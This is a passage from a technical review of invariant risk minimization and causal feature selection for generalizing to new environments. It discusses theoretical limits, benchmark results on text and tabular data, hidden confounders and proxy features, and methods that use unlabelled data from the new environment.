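| Average sum for cows | 2 | 2 | −2 |

The averages for camels are the same with the signs reversed. Neither greenness nor brightness has a stable link to the label, but their sum has the same distribution for each species in both training environments. If the two species are equally common, guessing "cow" when the sum is positive is right 92% of the time in both. Guessing from a feature of the animal's shape with an average of 1 for cows, −1 for camels and variance 1 would be right only 84% of the time. IRM's objective therefore favors using the sum, but guesses based on it are right only 8% of the time at test.

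A third training environment would help here, but a better penalty wouldn't, because the sum is invariant in the training data. If cows in the third environment had an average greenness of 1 and an average brightness of 0.2, the sum would average 1.2 instead of 2, and no other weighting of the two features would have the same link to the label in all three environments either.

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, prove the general result for a model of this kind, in which features are normally distributed around averages that depend on the label, and the input is a linear mixture of those features. Apart from degenerate cases, and with unlimited data, IRM finds the best predictor that uses only stable features if and only if there are more environments than spurious features. Otherwise, a predictor that uses spurious features satisfies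 IRM's condition and has a lower training loss than the best stable predictor. Under some further conditions, this is true even of a predictor that uses only spurious features, as in the example.

By this count, two environments are enough for the coloured digits, which have only one spurious feature. A collection of ordinary photographs could have hundreds, but few datasets come from hundreds of distinct environments.

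Arjovsky and colleagues have a theorem of their own, which requires more than

d − r + d/r

environments for an input of d numbers and a representation of rank r. For 10 causal and 10 non-causal features and a representation of rank 10, that is more than 12. They call the theorem pessimistic, and in simulations with this many features they used only three environments. IRM still estimated the weights more accurately than ordinary training or invariant causal prediction. The environments in these simulations differed only in the amount of random variation, which probably made the task easier than one where each spurious feature changes in its own way.

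For neural networks, having more environments than spurious features doesn't guarantee that the model ignores those features. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that ignores the spurious features on inputs close to the training environments and uses them on all other inputs. With 1,000 spurious features, it can agree with the invariant predictor on all but one in a trillion training inputs, so its penalty is negligible. In a new environment far enough from the training ones, it behaves like a model from ordinary training, and it is wrong almost every time if the correlations there are strongly reversed.

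The proof shows that such a predictor exists and would score well, but not that training would find it. Kamath and colleagues note that the proof also depends on training environments that barely overlap, so that the input alone is enough to identify which environment it came from. Rosenfeld and colleagues conclude that IRM can be trusted only when the training environments roughly cover the possible ones, and that ordinary training should work about as well in that case.

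### Benchmarks and the choice of environments

Early benchmark results were also discouraging. Kamath and colleagues cite a 2021 comparison by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, in which ordinary training, with the models and data augmentation of the time, matched the state of the art for generalising to new environments. Grunenwald and colleagues cite WILDS, a 2021 benchmark of naturally occurring shifts, on which IRM had no consistent advantage. These results are five years old and provide little evidence about newer models. In the more recent comparison by Qin and colleagues, the best method was a form of balancing, not IRM.

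Poorly chosen environments may explain some of the disappointing results. Grunenwald and colleagues describe a study by Dranker, He and Belinkov (2021) on pairs of sentences, in which IRM helped little when the environments were the natural genres of the text. It helped more when the researchers built environments that differed in how common a known bias was. If negation accompanies contradiction equally often in every genre, comparing genres can't reveal that it is a shortcut.

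Many datasets have no record of environments, so analysts have to create them by splitting the data. According to Peters and colleagues, this is safe if the variable used for the split is neither the label nor anything the label affects. The label is then still independent of the split given all the label's causes. For example, an analyst predicting a disease could split patients by year of birth, but not by length of hospital stay, which the disease affects. The condition protects against false discoveries, but the split may still not reveal anything.

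Creager and colleagues proposed using an algorithm to split the data into environments. It starts with a model trained in the ordinary way and searches for the two-part split across which that model is least invariant. IRM then uses the two parts as its environments.

The coloured digits show why this can work and why it can't work in general. In the pooled training data, the colour matches the label in 85% of images and the digit matches it in 75%, and the two matches are independent. Suppose we know only the pooled data and consider two ways of splitting them.

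| Split the images by | Colour matches label | Digit matches label | Feature that looks stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the colour matches the label | 100% and 0% | 75% and 75% | digit |
| Whether the digit matches the label | 85% and 85% | 100% and 0% | colour |

The pooled data don't favour either split, so an algorithm that chooses one must rely on a further assumption about which feature is spurious. Creager and colleagues assume that the ordinary model has learned the shortcut. That holds here, because the ordinary model relies on the colour, and the split that makes the colour look unstable is the right one. But with the mismatch rates that Kamath and colleagues used, the digit is the better predictor, and the ordinary model mostly relies on it. The same procedure would then tend to make the digit look unstable, which could lead IRM to discard the causal feature.

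This limit applies to any method that uses only pooled inputs and labels, because different causal structures can produce the same pooled data. To identify stable features, such a method also needs environment labels, another variable that carries information about the environments, or an assumption about what shortcuts look like.

### A test on text with known shortcuts

Grunenwald and colleagues tested IRM in environments designed to expose the shortcut. They applied each of the three mechanisms described earlier to three collections of text: book reviews labelled as helpful or not, news articles on four topics, and film plots labelled as thriller or romance. They kept the language model, DistilBERT, frozen and trained only a linear classifier on top of it, using either ordinary training or IRM.

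The table gives accuracy in percent on data like the training data ("familiar") and on data where the shortcut points the wrong way ("reversed").

| Mechanism | Text | Ordinary, familiar | IRM, familiar | Ordinary, reversed | IRM, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label generates feature | Books | 81.4 | 75.8 | 11.7 | 67.2 |
| Label generates feature | News | 81.0 | 76.9 | 41.7 | 79.8 |
| Label generates feature | Films | 81.2 | 79.0 | 14.7 | 72.8 |
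| Hidden cause | Books | 86.9 | 83.3 | 50.1 | 63.8 |
| Hidden cause | News | 86.2 | 74.5 | 24.4 | 69.9 |
| Hidden cause | Films | 74.0 | 71.8 | 62.2 | 69.1 |
| Selection | Books | 84.3 | 78.8 | 54.4 | 72.1 |
| Selection | News | 92.6 | 88.1 | 75.6 | 83.6 |
| Selection | Films | 79.4 | 71.6 | 20.9 | 70.1 |

In all nine cases, IRM was ahead on reversed data, by 6.9 to 58.1 points, and behind on familiar data, by 2.2 to 11.7 points. Its advantage on reversed data tended to grow with the difference in the shortcut's strength between the two training environments. If the strength is the same in both, the penalty cannot detect the shortcut.

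The design favours IRM. In six of the nine cases, the shortcut is a single, clear-cut feature: a word such as "moon" or "sun" that the researchers inserted before common words like "the". The selection cases instead use features already in the data, such as the length of a film description. The frozen language model also keeps the experiment close to the linear setting, where the theoretical results are most encouraging.

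A shortcut that only weakens in a new environment may still be worth using. With the coloured digits, predicting from colour is more accurate than predicting from the digit in any environment where fewer than 25% of the colours are mismatched. Tests on fully reversed data can't show how much the shortcut must weaken before IRM starts to help.

The hidden-cause experiments keep the hidden cause's effect on the label fixed, and Grunenwald and colleagues expect IRM to fail if that effect changes. They also tested on the original labels, which the hidden cause had not influenced, so a model that had learned to use the hidden cause was penalized twice.

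Grunenwald and colleagues chose λ by comparing accuracy on reversed data, which raises the same concern as in the original experiment with coloured digits. Their table of these comparisons is also hard to reconcile with the main results. In all twelve of its hidden-cause settings, ordinary training scores higher than every version of IRM. On news articles, ordinary training scores between 78.4% and 87.5% in the table, but only 24.4% in the main results. The table averages over different strengths of the correlation, which may account for some of the gap. However, Grunenwald and colleagues write that IRM was consistently ahead and don't discuss the conflict. The hidden-cause results therefore deserve less confidence than the other six.

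### Biographies and actors' names

Grunenwald and colleagues also tested a naturally occurring correlation, between gender and profession in short biographies. Each task was to tell a mostly male profession from a mostly female one. They resampled the biographies so that 99% of people in one training environment and 80% in the other had the more common gender for their profession. They also changed 25% of the training labels at random. In the test data, everyone had the less common gender for their profession.

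IRM raised average accuracy over ten pairs of professions from 43% to 79%. The gain was larger for pairs that DistilBERT represents similarly, probably because ordinary training relies more on gender when the professions are hard to tell apart. For attorneys and paralegals, the most similar pair, accuracy rose from 8.4% to 47.1%, which is still worse than guessing. For disc jockeys and paralegals, the gain of 6.6 points was smaller than the variation between runs.

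Actors' names were harder to deal with, perhaps because a language model already associates them with certain kinds of film. In 5% of a set of film reviews, a program replaced an actor's name with "Morgan Freeman" or "Adam Sandler". Freeman's name was put in positive reviews and Sandler's in negative ones, always in one training environment and 85% of the time in the other.

| Accuracy on test reviews | Ordinary training | IRM with λ = 100 |
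|---|---|---|
| Original text | 75.9% | 71.6% |
| Name that fits the label | 87.0% | 72.6% |
| Name that contradicts the label | 57.4% | 67.1% |

IRM made the model much less sensitive to the names but somewhat less accurate on the original text. With a lighter penalty (λ = 10), accuracy over all three conditions combined was slightly higher than with ordinary training (74.5% against 73.9%), but most of the sensitivity remained.

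The effect of a contradictory name also differed between the two actors. With λ = 100, contradictory names lowered accuracy by only 4.9 points on average, down from 18.6 with ordinary training. But putting Freeman's name into negative reviews lowered accuracy by 14.8 points, while putting Sandler's name into positive ones raised it by 5.1. The penalty did not remove the effect of Freeman's name, and it reversed the effect of Sandler's, which now counted in a review's favour. With λ = 75, the effect of Sandler's name almost vanished, but Freeman's still lowered accuracy by 12.4 points. None of the penalty weights tested removed both effects.

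## Hidden causes and the accuracy of causal predictors in new environments

Invariant causal prediction and IRM are meant to identify which features are causal. For many tasks, researchers already have a fair idea of the causes from subject knowledge, so they can skip this step and test whether a model that uses only causes does better in a new environment.

### A comparison on sixteen tasks

In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, Nastl and Hardt (2024) ran this check on 16 classification tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. The data are tables with columns such as age, education and habits. Each dataset covers several environments, such as racial groups in the diabetes task.

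Nastl and Hardt sorted the features with the help of published research, government sources and a medical practitioner. They used three categories:

- causal features, which almost certainly affect the label and which the label is unlikely to affect;
- arguably causal features, which include all the causal ones and any others that plausibly affect the label, even if the label may also affect them;
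- anti-causal features, which the label almost certainly affects and which are unlikely to affect it.

For diabetes, the features classified as causal were sex, education, marital status and past smoking. Obesity and diet are only arguably causal, because people change their diet after a diagnosis and insulin can cause weight gain. High blood pressure and heart disease are anti-causal. Having health insurance is also anti-causal, because the cost of treatment encourages people with diabetes to get it.

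| Task | All features | Arguably causal | Causal | Anti-causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 25 | 17 | 4 | 6 |
| Income | 23 | 15 | 4 | 3 |
| Unemployment | 26 | 21 | 11 | 3 |
| Voting | 54 | 36 | 8 | none |
| Childhood lead exposure | 7 | 6 | 5 | none |
| Hospital mortality | 7,491 | 1,445 | 5 | none |

For each set of features, they trained boosted decision trees, neural networks and several methods designed for new environments. They tuned every method using only data from the training environments. The main results come from about 42,000 trained models.

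In all 16 tasks, the models using all the features had the highest accuracy in both familiar and new environments, up to statistical error. Models using the arguably causal features did at least as well as models using only the causal features in all 16 tasks. In seven tasks, the models using only the causal features essentially predicted the most common label for everyone.

When the models moved to a new environment, accuracy fell significantly less with all features than with causal features alone in seven tasks. Hospital mortality was the only task where it fell less with causal features, and there the causal model again gave everyone the same label.

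Most surprisingly, adding the anti-causal features to the causal features improved accuracy in new environments in all five tasks. Used alone, the anti-causal features did no better than a constant guess in familiar environments, and in two of the tasks they did extremely badly in new ones. Similarly, the blood test for lung disease was stable only when used together with smoking.

None of the five causal methods tested on the eight tasks with enough training environments, IRM and four related methods, beat ordinary models that used the arguably causal features. Invariant causal prediction selected a variable as a cause in only one of the six tasks for which Nastl and Hardt report its result. The PC algorithm, which infers causal arrows from conditional independences, selected causes in four of 14 tasks. One of its supposed causes of unemployment was the number of weeks a person had worked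 in the past year, which is better described as a result of unemployment.

Nastl and Hardt trained another 460,000 models to check whether mistakes in how they sorted the features could explain the findings. They removed causal features one at a time, added single features to the arguably causal set, and tried 500 random subsets of features for each task. They also repeated the comparison with balanced accuracy, which gives each label equal weight. The conclusion held, with one exception. When the task was to predict whether a student would answer a question correctly, some models did better in new environments without the feature that records which skill the question tests, such as rounding. Nastl and Hardt could not explain this exception, but it doesn't favour causal predictors either, because the skill is clearly a cause of the answer.

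### Objections to the comparison

The causal sets are very small. Five of the 7,491 hospital features can hardly include everything that affects a patient's chance of dying, and Nastl and Hardt acknowledge that their strict rule may exclude real causes. A model with all the features therefore has many more causes than the causal model, as well as non-causal features.

*When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) helps to separate these two differences. It uses the same three nested feature sets on datasets from the same benchmark. The table gives average accuracy in percent over several datasets. Group DRO is a training method that minimises the loss on the group of examples where that loss is highest.

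| Method | Causal, familiar | Arguably causal, familiar | All, familiar | Causal, new | Arguably causal, new | All, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 81.2 | 84.8 | 85.2 | 69.9 | 76.7 | 77.0 |
| Neural network | 80.5 | 81.9 | 83.6 | 69.7 | 73.8 | 73.3 |
| Group DRO | 80.9 | 83.8 | 78.4 | 69.6 | 73.5 | 72.3 |
| IRM | 67.9 | 68.2 | 71.2 | 61.2 | 63.0 | 64.9 |

For boosted trees in new environments, the arguably causal features account for 6.8 of the 7.1 points gained and the remaining features for 0.3. For the neural network and Group DRO, adding the remaining features slightly reduced accuracy in new environments. These results are strong evidence that a narrow list of causes leaves out useful features, but much weaker evidence that clearly non-causal features help. But the arguably causal set isn't purely causal, because it includes features like obesity that the label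 also affects.

IRM's low scores probably reflect failed training. When Reddy and colleagues tuned the settings, IRM's accuracy on diabetes in familiar environments averaged 42.5%, with a standard deviation of 36.5 points. Five runs would produce these figures if the model classified everyone as healthy in two runs and everyone as diabetic in the other three.

A second objection, from *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (2025), is that Nastl and Hardt used causal features without first testing whether their link to the label was stable, and for several features it was not. On this reading, the study shows that the assumptions behind causal prediction fail in these datasets, but not whether causal predictors generalise when those assumptions hold. Nastl and Hardt largely agree. They say their results don't contradict the theory, and note that social scientists rarely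 expect causal effects to be universal. For example, smaller classes improved teaching in Tennessee but did much less in California.

This is a fair defence of the theory, but it doesn't help someone choose features for a real model. If experts using the medical literature can't identify a stable set of causes of diabetes, the advice to use only stable causes is hard to follow.

The third objection is that the tested shifts were too mild. None of the sixteen tasks has a shift like the reversed colours of the digit images. Salaudeen and colleagues (2025) argue that many benchmarks favour ordinary training because their shifts leave the useful spurious correlations intact. Zuo and Wang (2026), in *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection*, cite this argument to help explain why causal predictors so often disappoint.

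Nastl and Hardt offer a related explanation. They observe that if every environment is a reweighted version of the others, the classifier with the fewest errors in one has the fewest errors in all, and the best policy is to approximate it with every available feature. This is true if the weights depend only on the features, but not if they also depend on the label, as the curator's choices did for the coloured digits.

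### A stand-in for a missing cause

Mild shifts explain why extra features do little harm, but not why they help. These features may help because they carry information about unrecorded causes.

Take the drug example again, where the chance of recovery is 0.1, plus 0.2 with the drug and 0.6 if the illness is mild. Suppose that doctors assign the drug by coin toss, half of all cases are mild, and nobody records severity. The records do show whether each patient arrived by ambulance, as 90% of severe cases and 10% of mild ones do. The graph is

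drug → recovery ← severity → arrival ← E

Arrival has no effect on recovery. But a model that knows only about the drug can do no better than predict recovery for treated patients, which is right 60% of the time. With both features, the chances of recovery are:

| | Arrived without an ambulance | Arrived by ambulance |
|---|---|---|
| Drug | 0.84 | 0.36 |
| No drug | 0.64 | 0.16 |

The best guess is now that patients who came without an ambulance will recover, whether or not they get the drug. This guess is right 74% of the time.

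The proxy also helps when the hidden cause shifts. In a hospital where 90% of cases are mild, 84% of treated patients recover. The model that uses only the drug still predicts a 60% chance of recovery for each of them. The model that also uses arrival predicts 75% on average, because fewer patients come by ambulance. That is still too low, but it captures most of the change even though the model wasn't adjusted for the new patients.

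All this depends on the link between severity and arrival. In a remote region, relatives might rush severe cases to hospital by car while mild cases wait for an ambulance. Let m be the share of patients whose arrival matches their severity, meaning that severe cases come by ambulance and mild cases do not. The guess based on arrival is then right with probability 0.2 + 0.6m.

| Patients whose arrival fits their severity | Guess from the drug | Guess from arrival |
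|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60% | 74% |
| 67% | 60% | 60% |
| 50% | 60% | 50% |
| 10% | 60% | 26% |

The proxy improves the model's predictions as long as more than two thirds of patients fit the pattern. Its link to the hidden cause can therefore weaken considerably before the model would do better without it, but if the link fully reverses, using the proxy makes the predictions much less accurate.

### The argument from hidden confounding

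Reddy and colleagues consider a graph in which a hidden variable U affects both the features and the label, and how common each value of U is depends on the environment E. As an earlier section showed, no set of observed features can block the path E → U → Y. Reddy and colleagues conclude that a model should learn relationships specific to each environment instead of searching for a single invariant one.

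Reddy and colleagues illustrate this with a simulation in which Y rises with X inside every environment, but the average of U differs so much between environments that Y falls with X in the pooled data. This is another case of Simpson's paradox. A regression on X alone gets the direction wrong, and so do IRM and two other methods for prediction in new environments. Adding summaries of each environment's X values, such as their mean and spread, corrects the direction. They compare this to backdoor adjustment, because the summaries stand in for the hidden confounder. Adding a proxy for U improves the predictions further.

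Their main theorem uses mutual information, written I(A; B), which measures how much knowing A reduces our uncertainty about B. It is zero if the two are independent, and it can't exceed one bit if either is a yes-or-no variable. Let Φ be the model's representation of the features and Ŷ its prediction. The theorem says that

I(Y; Ŷ) = I(Φ; Y | E) − I(Φ; Y | Ŷ)

The left-hand side is the amount of information the prediction contains about the label. The first term on the right is the amount of information the representation contains about the label within each environment, and the second is the information in the representation that is lost in the prediction. The argument is that a model should therefore make its representation as informative about the label as possible within each environment in order to predict well.

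The theorem requires that U affect both the features and the label, and that the features be either all causes of the label or all effects of it. According to Reddy and colleagues, 11 of 16 benchmark datasets contain only features that cause the label, and the other five contain a few effects.

These conditions aren't enough. For any prediction computed from Φ, it is always true that

I(Y; Ŷ) = I(Φ; Y) − I(Φ; Y | Ŷ)

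so the theorem amounts to the claim that I(Φ; Y | E) equals I(Φ; Y). When the features cause the label, the proof relies on two inequalities:

I(Φ; E | Y) ≥ I(Φ; E)

I(Y; E) ≥ I(Y; E | Φ)

The proof justifies its two inequalities by noting which paths open or close when we condition on Y or Φ. But d-separation only shows whether two variables can be associated, not how strongly. By the rules of mutual information, the first inequality means that I(Φ; Y | E) is at least I(Φ; Y), and the second means that it is at most I(Φ; Y). Both inequalities can hold only if these quantities are equal, which is what the proof was meant to establish.

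A small counterexample confirms the problem. Suppose two environments are equally common, and U is always 0 in one and always 1 in the other. X equals U, and Y is 1 exactly when X and U are both 1. Across both environments, X determines Y and so provides one bit of information about it. Within either environment, X and Y never vary, so X provides no information about Y. If the model predicts Ŷ = X, the left-hand side of the theorem is 1 and the right-hand side is 0.

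The advice to learn environment-specific relationships may still be good, for the simpler reason that knowing the environment as well as the features can never reduce the information about the label. But a model can use that knowledge only if it can identify which familiar environment a new one resembles. Prashant, Khatami and colleagues study the same kind of shift in *Scalable Out-of-Distribution Robustness in the Presence of Unobserved Confounders*. According to Reddy and colleagues, the method in that paper trains a separate expert for each value of the hidden confounder and assumes that every value in the new environment also occurred in training.

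The experiments on real data give only limited support to the explanation. Reddy and colleagues estimated four kinds of shift in eight datasets, found all four in each, and took this as a sign of hidden confounding. For the change in the label given the features, I(Y; E | X), they report values between 1.88 and 2.13 for seven of the datasets. With a yes-or-no label, the true value can't exceed one bit, so these estimates must be wrong. Even accurate estimates would not show that hidden confounding caused the shifts. They mention that each state has its own eligibility rules for food stamps, and such rules can change the label directly, without any confounder.

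A simulation supports the role of extra features more clearly. With a known hidden confounder U, the error fell as Reddy and colleagues added more features caused by U. They also argue that adding such features makes the label depend less on the environment, given the features. In their graph, however, the environment affects only U, so a proxy's link to U never changes, an assumption that fails at the remote hospital.

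### Asking people what is missing

If unrecorded variables cause the problem, one remedy is to record them. Srivastava and colleagues, who gave the example of heart disease in a drug rehabilitation facility, ask people to supply the missing variables from common sense. Annotators see a training example and its label, then describe in their own words additional reasons why those features might lead to that label. For an underweight patient with heart disease, an annotator might suggest smoking.

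The method converts these descriptions into numerical vectors. It then trains the model to minimise the highest average loss among all groups above a certain size, with groups defined by the features and the annotations. Without the annotations, the worst group could be every example the model got wrong, which gives no information about what might plausibly change. The finished model uses only the original features, so nobody has to annotate new cases.

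Srivastava and colleagues report improvements of 5–10% at recognising digits when the hidden variable was each image's rotation, and of 1.5–5% on records of police stops in New York, where the hidden variable was location. The results depend on the quality of the annotations. The researchers' bound on the loss grows if the annotations are noisy, or if similar values of the hidden variable receive very different annotations. To reduce differences in phrasing, the researchers had each annotator describe many examples.

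The finished model still doesn't have the hidden variable as an input, so it has to give the same prediction to people with different risks. In the earlier heart disease figures, 40% of non-obese people who have smoked are ill, compared with 10% of those who haven't. A fifth of non-obese people in the general population have smoked. Suppose the method minimizes the highest average squared error across all groups that make up at least a fifth of this non-obese population. The error is highest for those who have smoked, so the best prediction by this measure is a 40% risk for everybody who isn't obese. That is close to the true rate of 37% in the rehabilitation facility, but far above the 16% in the general population.

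### Using unlabelled data from the new environment

A developer often has inputs from the new environment before anyone has labelled them. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* uses these inputs to work out how an unstable feature behaves there. Its method, Stable Feature Boosting, has four steps:

1. Learn a predictor from stable features in the training environments.
2. Use it to guess labels for the new inputs.
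3. Fit a new classifier to these guesses using only the unstable features, and correct it for the known error rate of the guesses.
4. Combine the stable and unstable predictions.

The coloured digits show how the correction works. In the test environment, the digit matches the label in 75% of images and the colour in a share k, which we don't know. If the two matches are independent, the colour agrees with the digit in a share

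0.75k + 0.25(1 − k) = 0.25 + 0.5k

of images. We can measure this agreement without labels, and in the test environment it is 30%. Solving for k gives 10%, which is the correct figure. The model should therefore predict the opposite of what the colour suggests. It will then be right 90% of the time, although the guesses it learned from were right only 75% of the time.

The method requires a stable feature that carries some information about the label in the new environment, and the stable and unstable features must be independent given the label and the environment. Suppose instead that in a new environment the colour matches the digit in 70% of images, whatever the label. The formula then gives k = 90%, but the colour matches the label in only 60% of images. The model would use the colour whenever it disagreed with the digit, and its accuracy would fall from 75% to 60%.

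The paper proves that under these conditions, and with enough unlabelled data, the method finds the best possible classifier for the new environment. The method may help less on real data. Reddy and colleagues note that ordinary training remained competitive with it on a medical dataset not built for the purpose.

Zuo and Wang make a simpler adjustment, which is to decide for each new environment whether to use the proxy at all. In their main example, Y has an observed cause C₂ and a hidden cause C₁, and X is a proxy that depends on both:

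Y = C₁ + C₂ + noise

X = C₁ − C₂ + noise

The causes and the noise terms are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Using C₂ alone gives a mean squared error of 2. Since X + C₂ is a noisy measurement of C₁, the best predictor with both features is C₂ + (X + C₂)/2, with an error of 1.5. The table shows how a shift of size d changes these errors if the predictors stay the same.

| Change in the new environment | Error with C₂ alone | Error with C₂ and X |
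|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 1.5 |
| Average of C₁ rises by d | 2 + d² | 1.5 + d²/4 |
| X gains extra noise of variance d² | 2 | 1.5 + d²/4 |
| Average of X rises by d, with C₁ unchanged | 2 | 1.5 + d²/4 |

If the hidden cause shifts by d = 4, the error is 18 without the proxy and 5.5 with it. If the proxy instead gains noise of the same size, the error is 2 without the proxy and 5.5 with it, so no fixed choice of features is best in both cases.

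These two shifts can be distinguished without labels, because extra noise increases the variance of X while a shift in C₁ changes its mean. Zuo and Wang's method fits one predictor for each set of features on the pooled training data. It then learns from the training environments which summaries of the inputs, such as variances and correlations, indicate that a given set will work best. In a new environment, it computes the same summaries and uses them to pick a set. Knowledge of the causal graph can restrict the choice.

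The last row of the table shows where this method must fail. A rise in the average of X looks the same whether C₁ caused it or the proxy itself shifted, but using the proxy improves predictions in the first case and, if d is above about 1.4, worsens them in the second. Zuo and Wang prove that no summary of the inputs is enough to choose the right features when two shifts look the same in the inputs but require different features. The method also needs training environments in which some shifts have disrupted the proxy. It beat fixed sets of features in simulations and two applications, though the gains were small in one of them, predicting income from census data.

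### The worst case and the likely case

Much of the disagreement about causal features comes from two different goals: minimizing loss in the worst environment that could arise, and maximizing accuracy in the environments that do arise.

The theory of causal prediction, like Arjovsky's theorem, gives a guarantee about the worst case over all interventions on the features, and it requires the data to include all of the label's causes. Nastl and Hardt's comparison instead measures accuracy under shifts that happened to occur between real groups of people, so a predictor can easily do well by one standard and poorly by the other.

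In the ambulance example, the better predictor depends on whether the goal is worst-case or average accuracy. The guess based on the drug is right 60% of the time in every hospital. No rule can guarantee more, because in a hospital where arrival is unrelated to severity, nothing predicts recovery better than the drug. The guess based on arrival is right 74% of the time in ordinary hospitals and 26% in those with the reversed pattern. Its average accuracy is higher than the drug-based guess's if fewer than about 29% of new hospitals are reversed.

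Causal features don't always give the best worst-case accuracy either. If arrival fits severity for at least 70% of patients in every hospital, the guess based on arrival is right at least 62% of the time and beats the causal guess in every hospital. In Nastl and Hardt's simulations, too, causal features gave the best accuracy in a new environment only when the shift was strong. Someone who wants to restrict a model to causes therefore needs a reason to expect large disruptions, and results from a benchmark without such disruptions can't provide that reason.

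Nastl and Hardt put the burden of proof on supporters of causal methods to find real datasets where these methods perform better. They suggest two medical tasks: predicting pneumonia deaths outside the hospitals that supplied the data, and predicting hospital deaths after a change in the clinical information system. A new system can change how staff record tests and symptoms, which could make many proxies unreliable at once while leaving the causes of death unchanged.
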